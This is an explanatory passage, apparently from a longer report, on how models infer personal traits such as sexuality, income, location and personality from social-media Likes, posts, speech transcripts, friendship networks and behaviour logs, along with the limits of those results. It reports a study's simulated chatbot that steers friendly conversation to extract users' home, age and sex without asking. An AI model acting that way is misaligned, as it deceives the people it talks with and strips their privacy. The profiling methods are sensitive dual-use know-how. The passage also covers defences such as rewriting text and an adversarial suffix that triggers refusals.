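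| Openness to experience | 20-item questionnaire | *r* = 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 20-item questionnaire | *r* = 0.40 |
| Intelligence | Reasoning test | *r* = 0.39 |
| Satisfaction with life | Questionnaire | *r* = 0.17 |

For the third row, Kosinski and colleagues write that their model correctly told gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of one gay and one straight man, so the figure is not the share of men flagged as gay who would be gay. Correlations also make predictions about one person look more accurate than they are. The volunteers' ages had a standard deviation of 10 years, so an age prediction at *r* = 0.75 is still typically off by about 6.6 years. For openness, a correlation of 0.43 means that the predictions account for only 18% of the differences between people.

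The researchers observed that the model's result for openness came close to the questionnaire's own reliability, measured as the correlation of 0.50 between the scores of people who took it twice. That correlation is a low standard, because it means many people's scores changed considerably between the two sittings. For the other personality traits, the model reached about half the questionnaire's reliability.

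The most useful Likes often had no obvious link to the trait they predicted. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages that were only slightly more common among gay users, such as Britney Spears. "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no apparent reason. People therefore can't hide a trait just by avoiding pages about it. Even one Like gave a prediction better than guessing, and each further Like added less than the one before.

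### Computers against friends

Two years later, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, compared such models with people. The sample was 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and ratings by their Facebook friends at 0.49. According to *Facebook's Infection*, the University of Cambridge's press release for the study, the model needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

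The comparison favoured the model in two ways. First, friends rated the volunteers on a form with only 10 items, which is a coarser measurement, though the researchers replied that these ratings were about as accurate as those in decades of earlier studies. Second, and harder to dismiss, "accurate" mostly meant close to the volunteers' descriptions of themselves. The model had been trained to match thousands of such descriptions, whereas a friend may see something that the person does not admit. The researchers also checked the judgments against outside facts. The model's ratings predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own.

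Later work has generally found weaker results for personality. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises two meta-analyses, studies that pool earlier results. Azucar and colleagues found correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, using various kinds of social media data. Marengo and Montag found an average correlation of about 0.3 in 2020, which accounts for 9% of the differences between people. Both meta-analyses found that adding demographic information improved predictions.

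Income is somewhat easier to predict than the average personality trait. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates alone, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with actual income. Adding the Facebook data to demographic data such as age and education explained a further 6 to 16 percentage points of the variation in income.

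### From counting words to embeddings

Text needs a different first step, because someone has to decide what to count. The simplest method uses a dictionary. The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), for example, has fixed lists of words for categories such as pronouns or negative emotion. It counts the words in a text that fall into each category and divides by the total number of words. If Nadia writes a 40-word post with three first-person pronouns, her score for that category is 7.5%. The scores then serve as features in a regression, as the Like components did.

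These counts are easy to interpret but are only weakly related to how people see themselves. Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), in *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people. On average, 52 LIWC categories together explained 5.1% of the differences in personality when the writers rated themselves and 38.5% when other people rated them. Only 20 of the 260 possible links between a trait and a category held for both kinds of rating. Word choice seems to be tied much more closely to the impression a person makes than to the person's self-image, so the accuracy of a text-based personality model depends heavily on whose ratings are used as labels.

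Word counts also ignore context. "I quit my job" and "I handed in my notice" mean the same thing but share only two words. A network trained on large amounts of text can turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and these two sentences get similar lists. Modellers can feed the numbers into the same kind of regression. They still need data from people whose traits are already labelled, and a model fitted to tweets about jobs may not work for forum posts about cooking.

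### Language models without a training set

A large language model can infer personal traits from text without a labelled training set. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this. The method is to put everything a person has written into a fixed prompt and have the model reason about the author, then give its three best guesses for each of eight attributes. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 named Melbourne, because that manoeuvre is particularly common there. It had learned about Melbourne's traffic from its general training text, without being trained on commenters with known addresses.

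The researchers tested nine models on 520 real Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to 2016. They didn't know these people's actual traits, so they spent about 112 hours reading the comments and labelling what they could infer. They scored the models on the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and at least one of its three guesses matched in 95.2%. It didn't have the forum names and search engines that the human readers had used. The researchers estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time, which would cut 112 hours to about half an hour.

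They also simulated a chatbot that steers a friendly conversation towards a user's home, age and sex without asking directly. Another copy of GPT-4 played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. These experiments don't show that real users would be equally forthcoming, but such a chatbot would give its operator facts that people had never chosen to post.

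Language models do not always beat older methods. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) compares the two at inferring people's interests and occupations. Google's Gemini did best, correctly identifying 78.3% of broad occupational groups and 61.9% of narrower ones. But a 2019 method given a few labelled examples got 70.1% of the broad groups right, slightly more than GPT-4o. A version of Llama got only 2.6% of the narrower groups right.

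### Invented people as a benchmark

Staab and colleagues did not publish the Reddit profiles they used, so other researchers could not test new methods on them. Several of the same researchers then built a replacement called SynthPAI, which contains 7,823 comments by 300 fictional people. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*.

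GPT-4 first wrote the profiles, each with an age, sex, income, home, birthplace, education, occupation, relationship status and writing style. Language models playing these people then held 103 Reddit-style discussions. The models were instructed to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without stating its contents. Finally, a model and a human reader marked which comments revealed something about the profile. The comments were convincing enough that 40 people who tried to tell them from real ones were right only 51.9% of the time.

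GPT-4's accuracy on the invented people was somewhat lower than on the real ones.

| Attribute | Real Reddit users | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% |

Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the bluntness of real users, who sometimes state their age, where they live and their income in a single post.

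### Tracing a guess back to particular posts

If a profiler outputs only "low income", its user cannot check the answer and the person profiled cannot tell which posts to delete. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by tracing predictions back to posts. The system extracts the people, places, activities and other concepts from each post separately, along with the relations between them. It joins these into a network for each user, in which every item keeps a link to its source post. To predict an attribute, it retrieves the relevant part of the network and asks GPT-4o for a prediction and the items that support it. In one case, the system inferred a low income from scattered remarks about budgeting, part-time work and studying, none of which mentioned income directly.

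GraphProfiler correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes on SynthPAI. It reached 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories, but that test covered only age and sex for 208 users. The extra structure did not improve accuracy, as the plain prompt from Staab and colleagues, run on the same model, scored 88.7% on SynthPAI and 92.1% on PANDORA. That method failed on seven PANDORA users whose histories were too long for a single prompt, whereas GraphProfiler returned an answer for everyone.

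The benefit is knowing which posts contain the evidence. For the typical PANDORA user, the system cited only about 3% of the posts. When the researchers gave a model only these posts, it got 51.9% of the attributes right, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. They then took 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts and reran the system. It was still right 73.3% of the time. When they deleted the same number of random posts instead, it was right 88.3% of the time, so some of the drop probably comes from small changes between runs. Most people with long posting histories have apparently revealed the same fact more than once.

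### Why the scores may flatter the models

Scores of 85% or more apply only to selected attributes, so they don't show that a model can infer all eight attributes of any person from their posts with that accuracy. Eight attributes for 520 Reddit users make 4,160 possible labels, but Staab and colleagues scored only 1,066, about a quarter, because the human readers had not found clear enough evidence for the rest. SynthPAI has labels for 1,110 of a possible 2,400, because it includes only attributes that a reader inferred correctly from the comments. The scores don't measure what a model does with the remaining attributes, including whether it guesses or reports insufficient evidence.

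Another weakness of the Reddit labels is that they record what careful readers believed. If a user's comments mislead the reader and the model in the same way, the model's wrong answer counts as correct. SynthPAI gives an idea of how often this could happen, because its people are invented and their attributes are known. Human labels matched the profiles in 83% of cases before the makers removed the errors.

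Synthetic people could also make the task easier by being more typical than real people. A language model that plays a nurse on a low income may give the same signs of low income that another language model would use to infer it. The lower scores on SynthPAI are evidence against a large effect of this kind, but they don't rule it out, because the ban on blunt statements pushes scores down.

Scoring rules matter at least as much. Khan and colleagues counted an answer as right if it was compatible with the label, for example an age range that contained the true age or the right country in place of the right city. Under these rules, GPT-4o with the plain prompt scored 88.7% on 700 selected labels. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model, benchmark and kind of prompt, and measured 70.6%. The 18-point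 difference comes from the choice of labels and the marking, not from progress in the models.

PANDORA's users stated their own age and sex in the short tags that Reddit shows beside a username, so the dataset doesn't rely on invented people or readers' guesses. But people who display their age next to every comment are probably less guarded than average, like the Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. Khan and colleagues removed comments in which users directly stated their age or sex, but this removes only the easiest clues.

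One alternative is to ask the people themselves. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 participants used a scale from 0 to 5 to rate what a language model had inferred about them from social media. Only 13 of the 252 ratings were below 4. However, the sample was tiny, and participants saw the model's answers before judging them. People tend to accept plausible descriptions of themselves, so a fairer test would record their own answers first.

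### How audio becomes features

A voice recording contains both sound and words, and a model can learn different things from each. The computer receives the sound as a list of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 per second for speech. A single reading carries almost no information, so software commonly starts by cutting the recording into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds. It then uses a calculation called the Fourier transform to find the energy at each frequency in a slice, and adds up the energy within each of about 80 frequency bands. These bands are narrow for low tones and wide for high ones, as in human hearing. One second of speech becomes a grid of 100 slices by 80 bands, called a spectrogram.

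Older systems computed a few dozen features from a speech recording, including the average pitch, its variation and the length of pauses. Newer ones pass the spectrogram or the raw readings through a large neural network already trained on many thousands of hours of speech. One way to train such a network is to hide short stretches of a recording and have it predict them from the rest, which requires no labels. The network produces an embedding for every few hundredths of a second, and the software averages these into one embedding for the whole recording. A small classifier, trained on recordings of speakers whose age or sex is known, then predicts these traits from the embedding.

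Such classifiers identify some traits very accurately. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 98.0% for a speaker's sex, which is unsurprising because men's voices are on average nearly an octave lower than women's. It cites 83.0% for English accents and only 69.5% for age, even with just three age groups.

### What a transcript still gives away

Tsaprazlis and colleagues mainly studied what can be inferred about speakers from their speech without the sound. They collected transcripts of more than 12,500 podcast speakers and gave models two samples at a time, one of about 200 words and one of 20 utterances. The models had to judge whether both came from the same speaker, or from two speakers of the same sex, accent or age group.

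The researchers report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of true matches the model misses equals the share of non-matches it accepts. It is 0 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing. These are the rates for samples from different episodes in one of the two podcast collections. SentenceBERT is an embedding model, and the other two are language models.

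| Shared by the two samples? | SentenceBERT | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.281 |
| Accent (North American or other) | 0.494 | 0.268 | 0.320 |
| Sex | 0.484 | 0.377 | 0.420 |
| Age group | 0.469 | 0.459 | 0.481 |

The embedding model recognises speakers partly by their topics. When both samples came from the same episode, and so covered much the same topics, its error rate for speakers rose to 0.460, while those of GPT-5-mini and Llama rose only to 0.345 and 0.322. The language models must therefore rely on something about how people talk, though the researchers did not establish what. The accent result is particularly hard to explain from words alone. Possible clues include regional vocabulary, place names and the mistakes that transcription software makes with some accents.

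The error rate of 0.377 for sex can't be compared directly with the 97.8% accuracy that GPT-4 reached on Reddit, because the tasks differ. The podcast test asked whether two speakers had the same sex, and to answer correctly a model in effect has to be right about both or wrong about both. If it guessed each speaker's sex separately and erred equally often for men and women, an error rate of 0.377 for pairs would correspond to about 75% correct guesses for single speakers. The Reddit figure also covers only users whose sex a reader could work out, whereas the podcast test included speakers who gave no hint of theirs.

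All eight models in the study predicted age at close to chance, with a best rate of 0.447. Transcripts may still contain information about age, because the age labels were unreliable. Software assigned them from the voice recordings, and human listeners agreed with it on only 64% of the recordings they checked, so even an excellent model would have scored badly.

Models with similar equal error rates can also differ in how useful they are to someone searching for one speaker among many, who can tolerate very few false matches. GPT-5-mini and Llama have almost identical equal error rates, but at a threshold that accepts 1% of non-matching pairs, GPT-5-mini found 27.7% of the true speaker matches and Llama found 13.3%.

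### Rewriting text as a defence

The standard way to protect a text is to mask the names, places, dates and numbers in it. This works fairly well against explicit statements but badly against hints. When Staab and colleagues ran a commercial masking tool over their Reddit comments, GPT-4's accuracy for location fell from about 86% to 55%, even though the tool was supposed to remove every place. Across all the masked attributes, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the easiest labels but only from 69.2% to 61.5% for the hardest, because local slang or a remark about a hook turn contains nothing that such a tool would detect as personal.

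Rewriting text with a language model hides personal attributes better than masking does. In Yan and colleagues' method, one model infers the attribute and explains its reasoning step by step, while another identifies the words to which it gave the most weight. A third step rewrites those passages, and the process repeats. On SynthPAI, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.6% to 33.9%, compared with 41.9% for an earlier rewriting method. Masking had left GPT-4 at 62%.

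Location is the easiest attribute to hide by rewriting text. In a test with a smaller Llama model, rewriting reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 6.9% for location, but only from 79.3% to 52.8% for gender and from 51.3% to 41.3% for income. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that rewriting can't fully protect attributes with few possible values. For gender, however, 52.8% is about what random guessing would achieve, so the rewriting had removed nearly all the useful information. Rewriting did fail to protect income, since the model still did better than guessing among several income bands.

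The same researchers also wrote a program that searches for a string of characters which, when added to the end of a post, makes a language model refuse to profile the post's author. Combining the string with rewriting reduced profiling accuracy to below 5% on the openly available models for which they had optimised it. The search needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so they could not run it on GPT-4o or Gemini. Someone who collects posts in bulk could also delete the odd-looking ending before running the profiler.

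Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested only one remedy for speech, which was releasing less of it. Cutting the unknown speaker's sample from 200 words to 50 raised GPT-5-mini's error rate for matching speakers from 0.285 to 0.350. Giving the model fewer utterances from the known speaker made less difference, so someone who already has hours of recordings on the web can still make matching slightly harder by keeping new transcripts short.

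## Inferring facts about a person from their social connections

A model can also use data about other people. If a social network has a list of Nadia's friends, it can estimate her age, home town or politics from theirs, even if she has left her profile empty. This works because connected people tend to resemble each other, a pattern called *homophily*. People choose friends who are like them, friends influence each other, and people who live, work or study in the same place have things in common before they meet.

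Homophily is much stronger for some traits than for others. Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010), in *You Are Who You Know*, measured it on Facebook. They took the share of friendships in which both people had the same value of a trait and divided it by the share expected if the values were distributed at random. A result of 1 means no homophily. In the New Orleans network, the result was 53.2 for high school, 2.87 for home town and 1.86 for political views.

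### Scoring a person from five friends

Suppose Nadia has five friends on a social network, four of whom are runners, and the company that runs the network wants to estimate whether she runs. The simplest method is a majority vote among her friends, which gives "yes". *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a vote as one of its standard privacy attacks. But a vote doesn't account for how common running is or how strongly runners tend to befriend other runners.

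A better method works like probabilistic record matching. It starts with the odds that a random person runs and adjusts them for each friend. Suppose 20% of people run, so the starting odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and that half of a runner's friends are runners, compared with 12.5% of a non-runner's. Each friend who runs multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.125 = 4, and each friend who doesn't multiplies them by 0.5/0.875 ≈ 0.57. For someone with four friends who run and one who doesn't, the odds are 0.25 × 4⁴ × 0.57 ≈ 36.6, a probability of about 97%.

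If homophily were weaker, so that runners made up 25% of a runner's friends and 18.75% of a non-runner's, the same five friends would give only a 42% probability that the person runs, and the majority vote would more likely be wrong than right. The calculation also treats the friends as independent. If the four runners are sisters who took up the sport together, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and counting them as one friend lowers the earlier 97% to 36%.

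In 2007, two MIT students, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, built an early model of this kind. They fitted a logistic regression to 4,080 Facebook profiles from the university's network to predict users' sexual orientation from the percentage of their friends who said they were gay men. Gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did, according to the study's abstract, reprinted by FlowingData. Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* reports that the students could not check all their predictions and relied partly on what they knew from outside Facebook about the people involved.

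When a trait is rare, a small error rate can make most positive predictions wrong, as with rare matches between records. If 4% of a population is gay, even a model that recognises every gay person must also classify more than 95.8% of straight people correctly for most of the people it flags to be gay (calculated with a formula from Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018).

### Spreading labels through a network

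Often Nadia's friends have not stated the trait either. *Label spreading* deals with this by using friends of friends and people still further away:

1. The program gives everyone who has stated the trait a fixed score, 1 for runners and 0 for non-runners. Everyone else starts at 0.5.
2. It replaces each unknown score with the average of that person's friends' scores.
3. It repeats the second step until the scores stop changing.

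Suppose Nadia has only two friends, Ana and Eva. Ana runs, and Eva hasn't said whether she does. Eva's only other friend is Carl, who doesn't run. After one round, Nadia's score is 0.75 and Eva's is 0.25, and they eventually settle at 0.67 and 0.33. Carl has lowered Nadia's score even though the two have never met.

Mislove and colleagues used a related method that starts with some known members of a group and looks for the rest. At each step, it adds the person who most increases the share of the group's friendships that stay inside the group, compared with the share expected by chance. It stops when no addition would increase this further. The researchers tested it on 1,220 undergraduates at Rice University, using the university's directories to find each student's residential college, year and major. Given 20% of a college's members, the method found over 80% of the others, and over 95%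 of the students it identified belonged to the college.

The method failed for majors, even though friends shared a major 2.33 times as often as expected by chance. If the 52 majors were equally popular, only about 4.5% of friendships would be between students with the same major. Friends shared a college 4.49 times as often as expected, which would be about half of all friendships if the nine colleges were equal in size. Friends are therefore a useful guide to a trait with many possible values only if they share it far more often than expected by chance.

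Results were also weaker outside the university. In New Orleans, the researchers examined 7,203 groups of users who shared an entry in their profiles, such as a school or a favourite film, and only 92 of these groups formed clear clusters of friends. Given a quarter of the members of such a cluster, the method found about 75% of the rest with a precision of 35%. The true precision was probably higher, because the researchers counted users who had left the entry blank as errors.

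### Finding a partner from the pattern of friendships

The pattern of a person's friendships can reveal facts about them even if nobody has stated any traits. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) took about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a partner and tried to pick out that partner from among each user's friends.

Choosing the friend with whom a user has the most mutual friends tends to select colleagues and classmates rather than the user's partner. Nadia may share thirty friends with a colleague, all of whom work at the same company and know each other. She may share fewer with her husband, but those friends include her sister, an old classmate and a running partner who have never met. Backstrom and Kleinberg's measure, *dispersion*, counts the pairs of mutual friends who are not friends with each other and have no other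 friend in common within Nadia's circle. Their best version divides this count by the number of mutual friends and gives more weight to mutual friends who themselves score highly.

| How the program chose the partner | All users | Married | In a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most mutual friends | 24.7% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
| Highest dispersion | 50.6% | 60.7% | 34.4% |
| Most photos together | 41.5% | 44.9% | 34.7% |
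| Friendship patterns and activity combined | 70.5% | 71.6% | 68.2% |

The last row comes from a model with 120 inputs, including messages and profile views. The researchers tested it on a sample of about 73,000 users.

These figures depend on knowing that one of the friends is the partner. When the researchers used friendship patterns to predict whether a user was in a relationship at all, they were right 61.6% of the time. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 59.8% of the time, and a model using age, gender, country and time on Facebook reached 67.9%. Single people also have relatives and close friends who know several parts of their lives.

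### Turning a position in the network into numbers

Label spreading has to start again for each new trait. A *node embedding*, which is an embedding of a person's position in the network, can help predict many traits. One common method, DeepWalk, treats the network like a text:

1. Starting from Nadia, the program moves to one of her contacts at random, then to one of that person's contacts, and so on for a few dozen steps. It takes several such walks from every person.
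2. It treats each walk as a sentence and each person as a word.
3. It trains a small model to predict which people appear close to a given person in the walks. The numbers the model learns for each person are the embedding.

People who often appear in the same walks get similar embeddings. Modellers can then predict a trait from these embeddings in the same way as they do from the scores computed from Likes.

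A *graph neural network* learns from the connections and the labels together. Each person starts with a list of features, such as age and past purchases. In each layer, the network averages the lists of each person's contacts, multiplies this average and the person's own list by learned weights, and combines the two into a new list. After two layers, Nadia's list also reflects the features of her friends' friends. A final step turns the list into a prediction, and training adjusts all the weights to reduce prediction errors.

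The largest recent tests cover the whole population of the Netherlands. Pial, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks*, chose DeepWalk over graph neural networks because it is simple enough for a network of this size and is not tied to one task. Their network, which Statistics Netherlands built from official registers, links about 17 million people through 1.4 billion ties between relatives, housemates, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. An ordinary random walk that reaches someone's sister is as likely to move next to any one of her colleagues as to her husband. The researchers made the walks tend to stay with one kind of tie and recorded which kind each step used. Recording the kind of tie improved predictions on all 13 tasks.

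The model accounted for 26% of the variation in the logarithm of taxable income in 2022 using only a person's network position in 2016. Embeddings of network position from 2020 did no better. The 2016 embeddings also predicted whether people identified as Turkish, with an AUC above 0.8. Their predictions of whether people took medication for anxiety or depression were no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5. A trait can be predicted from connections only if people who have it are connected in some distinctive way.

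*Population-Scale Network Embeddings Expose Educational Divides in Network Structure* (Lüken, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues, 2025) used the same Dutch network to predict who voted for right-wing populist parties in 2023. The embeddings predicted this better than chance, but their AUC was 0.09 lower than that of a model using individual characteristics such as education and trust in the government. Adding the best embeddings to those characteristics raised the AUC by only 0.011. In this case, data on connections were mainly useful as a substitute for missing data about the person.

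### How much friends' posts reveal

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied how well friends' posts can substitute for a person's own. They collected about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most. They estimated the highest share of a user's next words that any algorithm could predict correctly from earlier posts, rather than training a model to make the predictions.

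The estimate relies on repeated wording. For each word *i* in the user's posts, the researchers found Λᵢ, the length of the shortest sequence starting there that had not already appeared in a contact's earlier posts. Longer sequences mean that more of the user's wording had appeared before. They then calculated the uncertainty about the next word in bits:

*h* = *N*ᵤ log₂ *N*꜀ / ΣΛᵢ

Here *N*ᵤ and *N*꜀ are the numbers of words the user and the contact wrote. An *h* of 6 bits is equivalent to choosing among 2⁶ = 64 equally likely words. A standard inequality converts *h* into the upper limit on correct predictions.

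Predictions from a user's own past posts had an average accuracy limit of about 53%, and the posts of eight or nine contacts were enough to match it. Extrapolating to many more contacts gave a limit of 60.8% without the user's own posts and 64.0% with them. The study's best-known result, that social ties alone provide 95% of the achievable accuracy, is the ratio of 60.8% to 64.0% and doesn't mean that anyone can predict a person with 95% accuracy.

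Much of this predictability comes from ordinary English and the news of the day. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the real contacts with randomly chosen users, or the contacts' posts with random ones from the same hours, the limit on predictability was still 51.2%. Real contacts add 9.6 percentage points, and real contacts plus the user's own posts add 12.8. By this stricter comparison, contacts alone provide about 75% of the information specific to the user.

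Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could in principle profile someone who has left or never joined. However, they identified each user's contacts from the user's own posts, and some of the contacts' posts were probably replies to the user. A platform would have neither those posts nor those replies for someone who never joined. The researchers also note that contacts may behave differently once a user leaves.

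### People without an account

A platform can learn who a non-member knows from its members' address books. Suppose Nadia has no account, but twelve members who have her number let the platform's app read their phone contacts. The platform can tell that these twelve people know the same non-member. It could then estimate her traits from theirs, although she has never agreed to its terms. Critics call this kind of record about a non-member a *shadow profile*.

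Researchers can test this with past data by treating people who joined a network late as non-members, predicting their traits from people who had joined earlier, and comparing the predictions with what the newcomers later stated. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) did this for sexual orientation, using over 3 million public profiles from Friendster, a forerunner of Facebook. Predictions generally improved as the network grew, but not significantly for gay women. The model identified only 9% of gay men when about a tenth of their friends in the network were gay men. A later study of such data, *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017), found that network growth and members' willingness to share their contacts reinforced each other's effect on accuracy.

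Location is easier to predict. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) guessed that each Twitter user lived in the most common city among friends who had joined before them and used Twitter's phone app. They named the right city in 32% of cases, with a median error of 69 km. Guesses based on random users had a median error of 6,309 km, but this is an easy standard to beat because the users came from all over the world. The researchers identified friends from messages that users sent after joining, so these may include friends they met through Twitter.

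Address books can even reveal ties between two people who are not on the platform. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, predicted whether two non-members in the same member's email contacts knew each other. Under certain conditions, their predictions were correct about 40% of the time, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2012).

There is less evidence about what platforms do. Garcia recounts in *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* that a Facebook bug exposed private information about 6 million users in 2013, and that some of them found mobile numbers in their own hidden records. Facebook had collected such details from other people's contact lists, according to Sarigol and colleagues. The incident shows that Facebook stored contact details its users had not supplied, but not that it predicted the traits of people without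 accounts. Sarigol and colleagues state that they provide no evidence that shadow profiles exist, and Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports the same caution from Garcia about his 2017 study.

### When a shared setting explains the resemblance

Friends may be alike because they share a setting, not because they chose or influenced each other, but for many predictions the reason doesn't matter. Rice assigned its undergraduates to residential colleges at random, so they could not have chosen a college to be with similar people. Their friendships still predicted their colleges very well, because students who live and eat together become friends. The Dutch network records only links between relatives and between people who share a setting, such as a street, school or employer, not friendships.

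The reason friends resemble each other matters more when a model already has data about the setting they share. If Nadia's friends resemble her mainly because they live in the same area, they add little to a prediction that already uses her address. They also can't help distinguish her from her neighbours, just as a credit score based only on a postcode can't. If she moves, her old friends become a worse guide to habits that depend on where she lives.

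The difference between influence and resemblance matters most when someone wants to change behaviour as well as predict it. Suppose the sports shop gives Ana free running shoes in the hope that Nadia will copy her and buy a pair. If both women run because they live beside the same park, Ana's running predicts Nadia's well, but the gift may not affect what Nadia buys. Bagrow and colleagues point out that observational data can hardly separate influence from resemblance. The shop would need to run an experiment, giving shoes to randomly chosen customers and comparing their friends' purchases with those of other customers' friends.

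## Predicting a person's next action from their past actions

A model can predict what someone will do without first inferring any trait. Nadia's shop did this when it used three features to predict whether she would buy the shoe. Newer models take a person's history of actions itself as input, event by event. Their methods come from language models, which learn to predict missing or upcoming words in a text. Here, a list of things a person has done replaces the text.

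### From records to tokens

Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so engineers applying the same methods to behaviour must decide how to turn a person's history into tokens. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for payments. Each payment gets one token for its direction (money in or out), one for its size (in 21 ranges), and one each for the month, the day of the month and the weekday. The words of the payment's description follow as ordinary text tokens. Nadia's purchase of energy gels might become "money out", "10 to 20 euros", "March", "12", "Wednesday", "energy", "gels". Writing all of this as ordinary text would take about four times as many tokens, so far fewer payments would fit in the model's input.

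A sequence preserves the order of a person's actions, which is lost when the actions are only counted. Suppose two customers have each viewed a shoe's page twice and bought the shoe once. One viewed the page twice before buying, while the other bought the shoe and then went back to the page twice, perhaps to find out how to return it. A model that has only the counts must make the same prediction for both.

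The timing of past actions also helps predict the next one. If someone buys energy gels every four weeks and last bought them 27 days ago, they will probably buy more soon. Someone who bought the same number of packs, but all of them last summer, may have given up running.

### From matrix factorisation to Transformers

An older method, *matrix factorisation*, ignores the order and timing of actions. It compresses a large table of customers and products into a short list of numbers for each customer and each product, much as the method used by Kosinski and colleagues did with Likes. To predict a customer's interest in a product, the model multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If Nadia's list is (0.9, 0.2) and the shoe's is (0.8, 0.1), the predicted interest is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The table records that Nadia looked at the shoe, and perhaps how often, but not what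 she did before or afterwards.

*Recurrent neural networks* process the events one at a time, using each one to update a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the events so far. The order of the events affects the final summary, but the influence of early events tends to fade in a long history.

A *Transformer*, a design that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, compares every event directly with the others. For each event, it calculates how relevant the others are and weights their information accordingly. A purchase from last year can therefore affect the prediction as directly as one from yesterday. SASRec (2018) used a Transformer to predict a user's next item from the items before it. BERT4Rec (2019) instead hid items throughout the history and predicted them from the items on both sides.

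*Encode Me If You Can* (Klenitskiy, Fatkulin and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of model on the same shopping logs. The team had entered a competition in which entrants turned each customer's purchases, basket changes, page visits and searches into one embedding. The organisers' software then used the embeddings to predict each customer's behaviour over the next 14 days. The scores below are based mainly on AUC. The sequence models are recurrent networks trained to compress a history into an embedding and rebuild the history from it.

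| Source of the embedding | Will the customer stop coming? | Which categories will they buy? | Which products will they buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation of page visits | 0.724 | 0.747 | 0.724 |
| Hand-made features | 0.799 | 0.743 | 0.697 |
| Sequence with all details but no dates | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.764 |
| Sequence with all details and the week | 0.809 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Sequence with only the day and type of event | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.772 |
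| All methods combined | 0.821 | 0.813 | 0.791 |

Adding the week improved all three predictions. The fifth model had no information about which products or pages a customer had looked at, yet it was the best single model at predicting who would stop coming. Hand-made features did almost as well, but they included some timing, such as the change in activity from one week to the next and the average gap between events. Sequences had a much larger advantage in predicting which products people would buy.

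Klenitskiy and colleagues also trained two Transformers to predict the next event, and both did worse than the recurrent networks. Each Transformer used only part of the data, either page visits or product events, so this was not a fair test of the two designs. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the type of network in a payment model they had built at Visa. The model correctly predicted the merchant of a card's next payment 14.2% of the time with a Transformer, compared with 11.7% and 11.0% with two kinds of recurrent network.

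### The Teads model, step by step

Teads, an advertising company that bids for space on other companies' web pages, published the design of a *user foundation model* in 2026. This is a large model trained on many people's action histories. Many later models use its embeddings. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (Vernier, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier models of this kind relied on people logging in. Teads has only short, disconnected histories, and none for people who have opted out.

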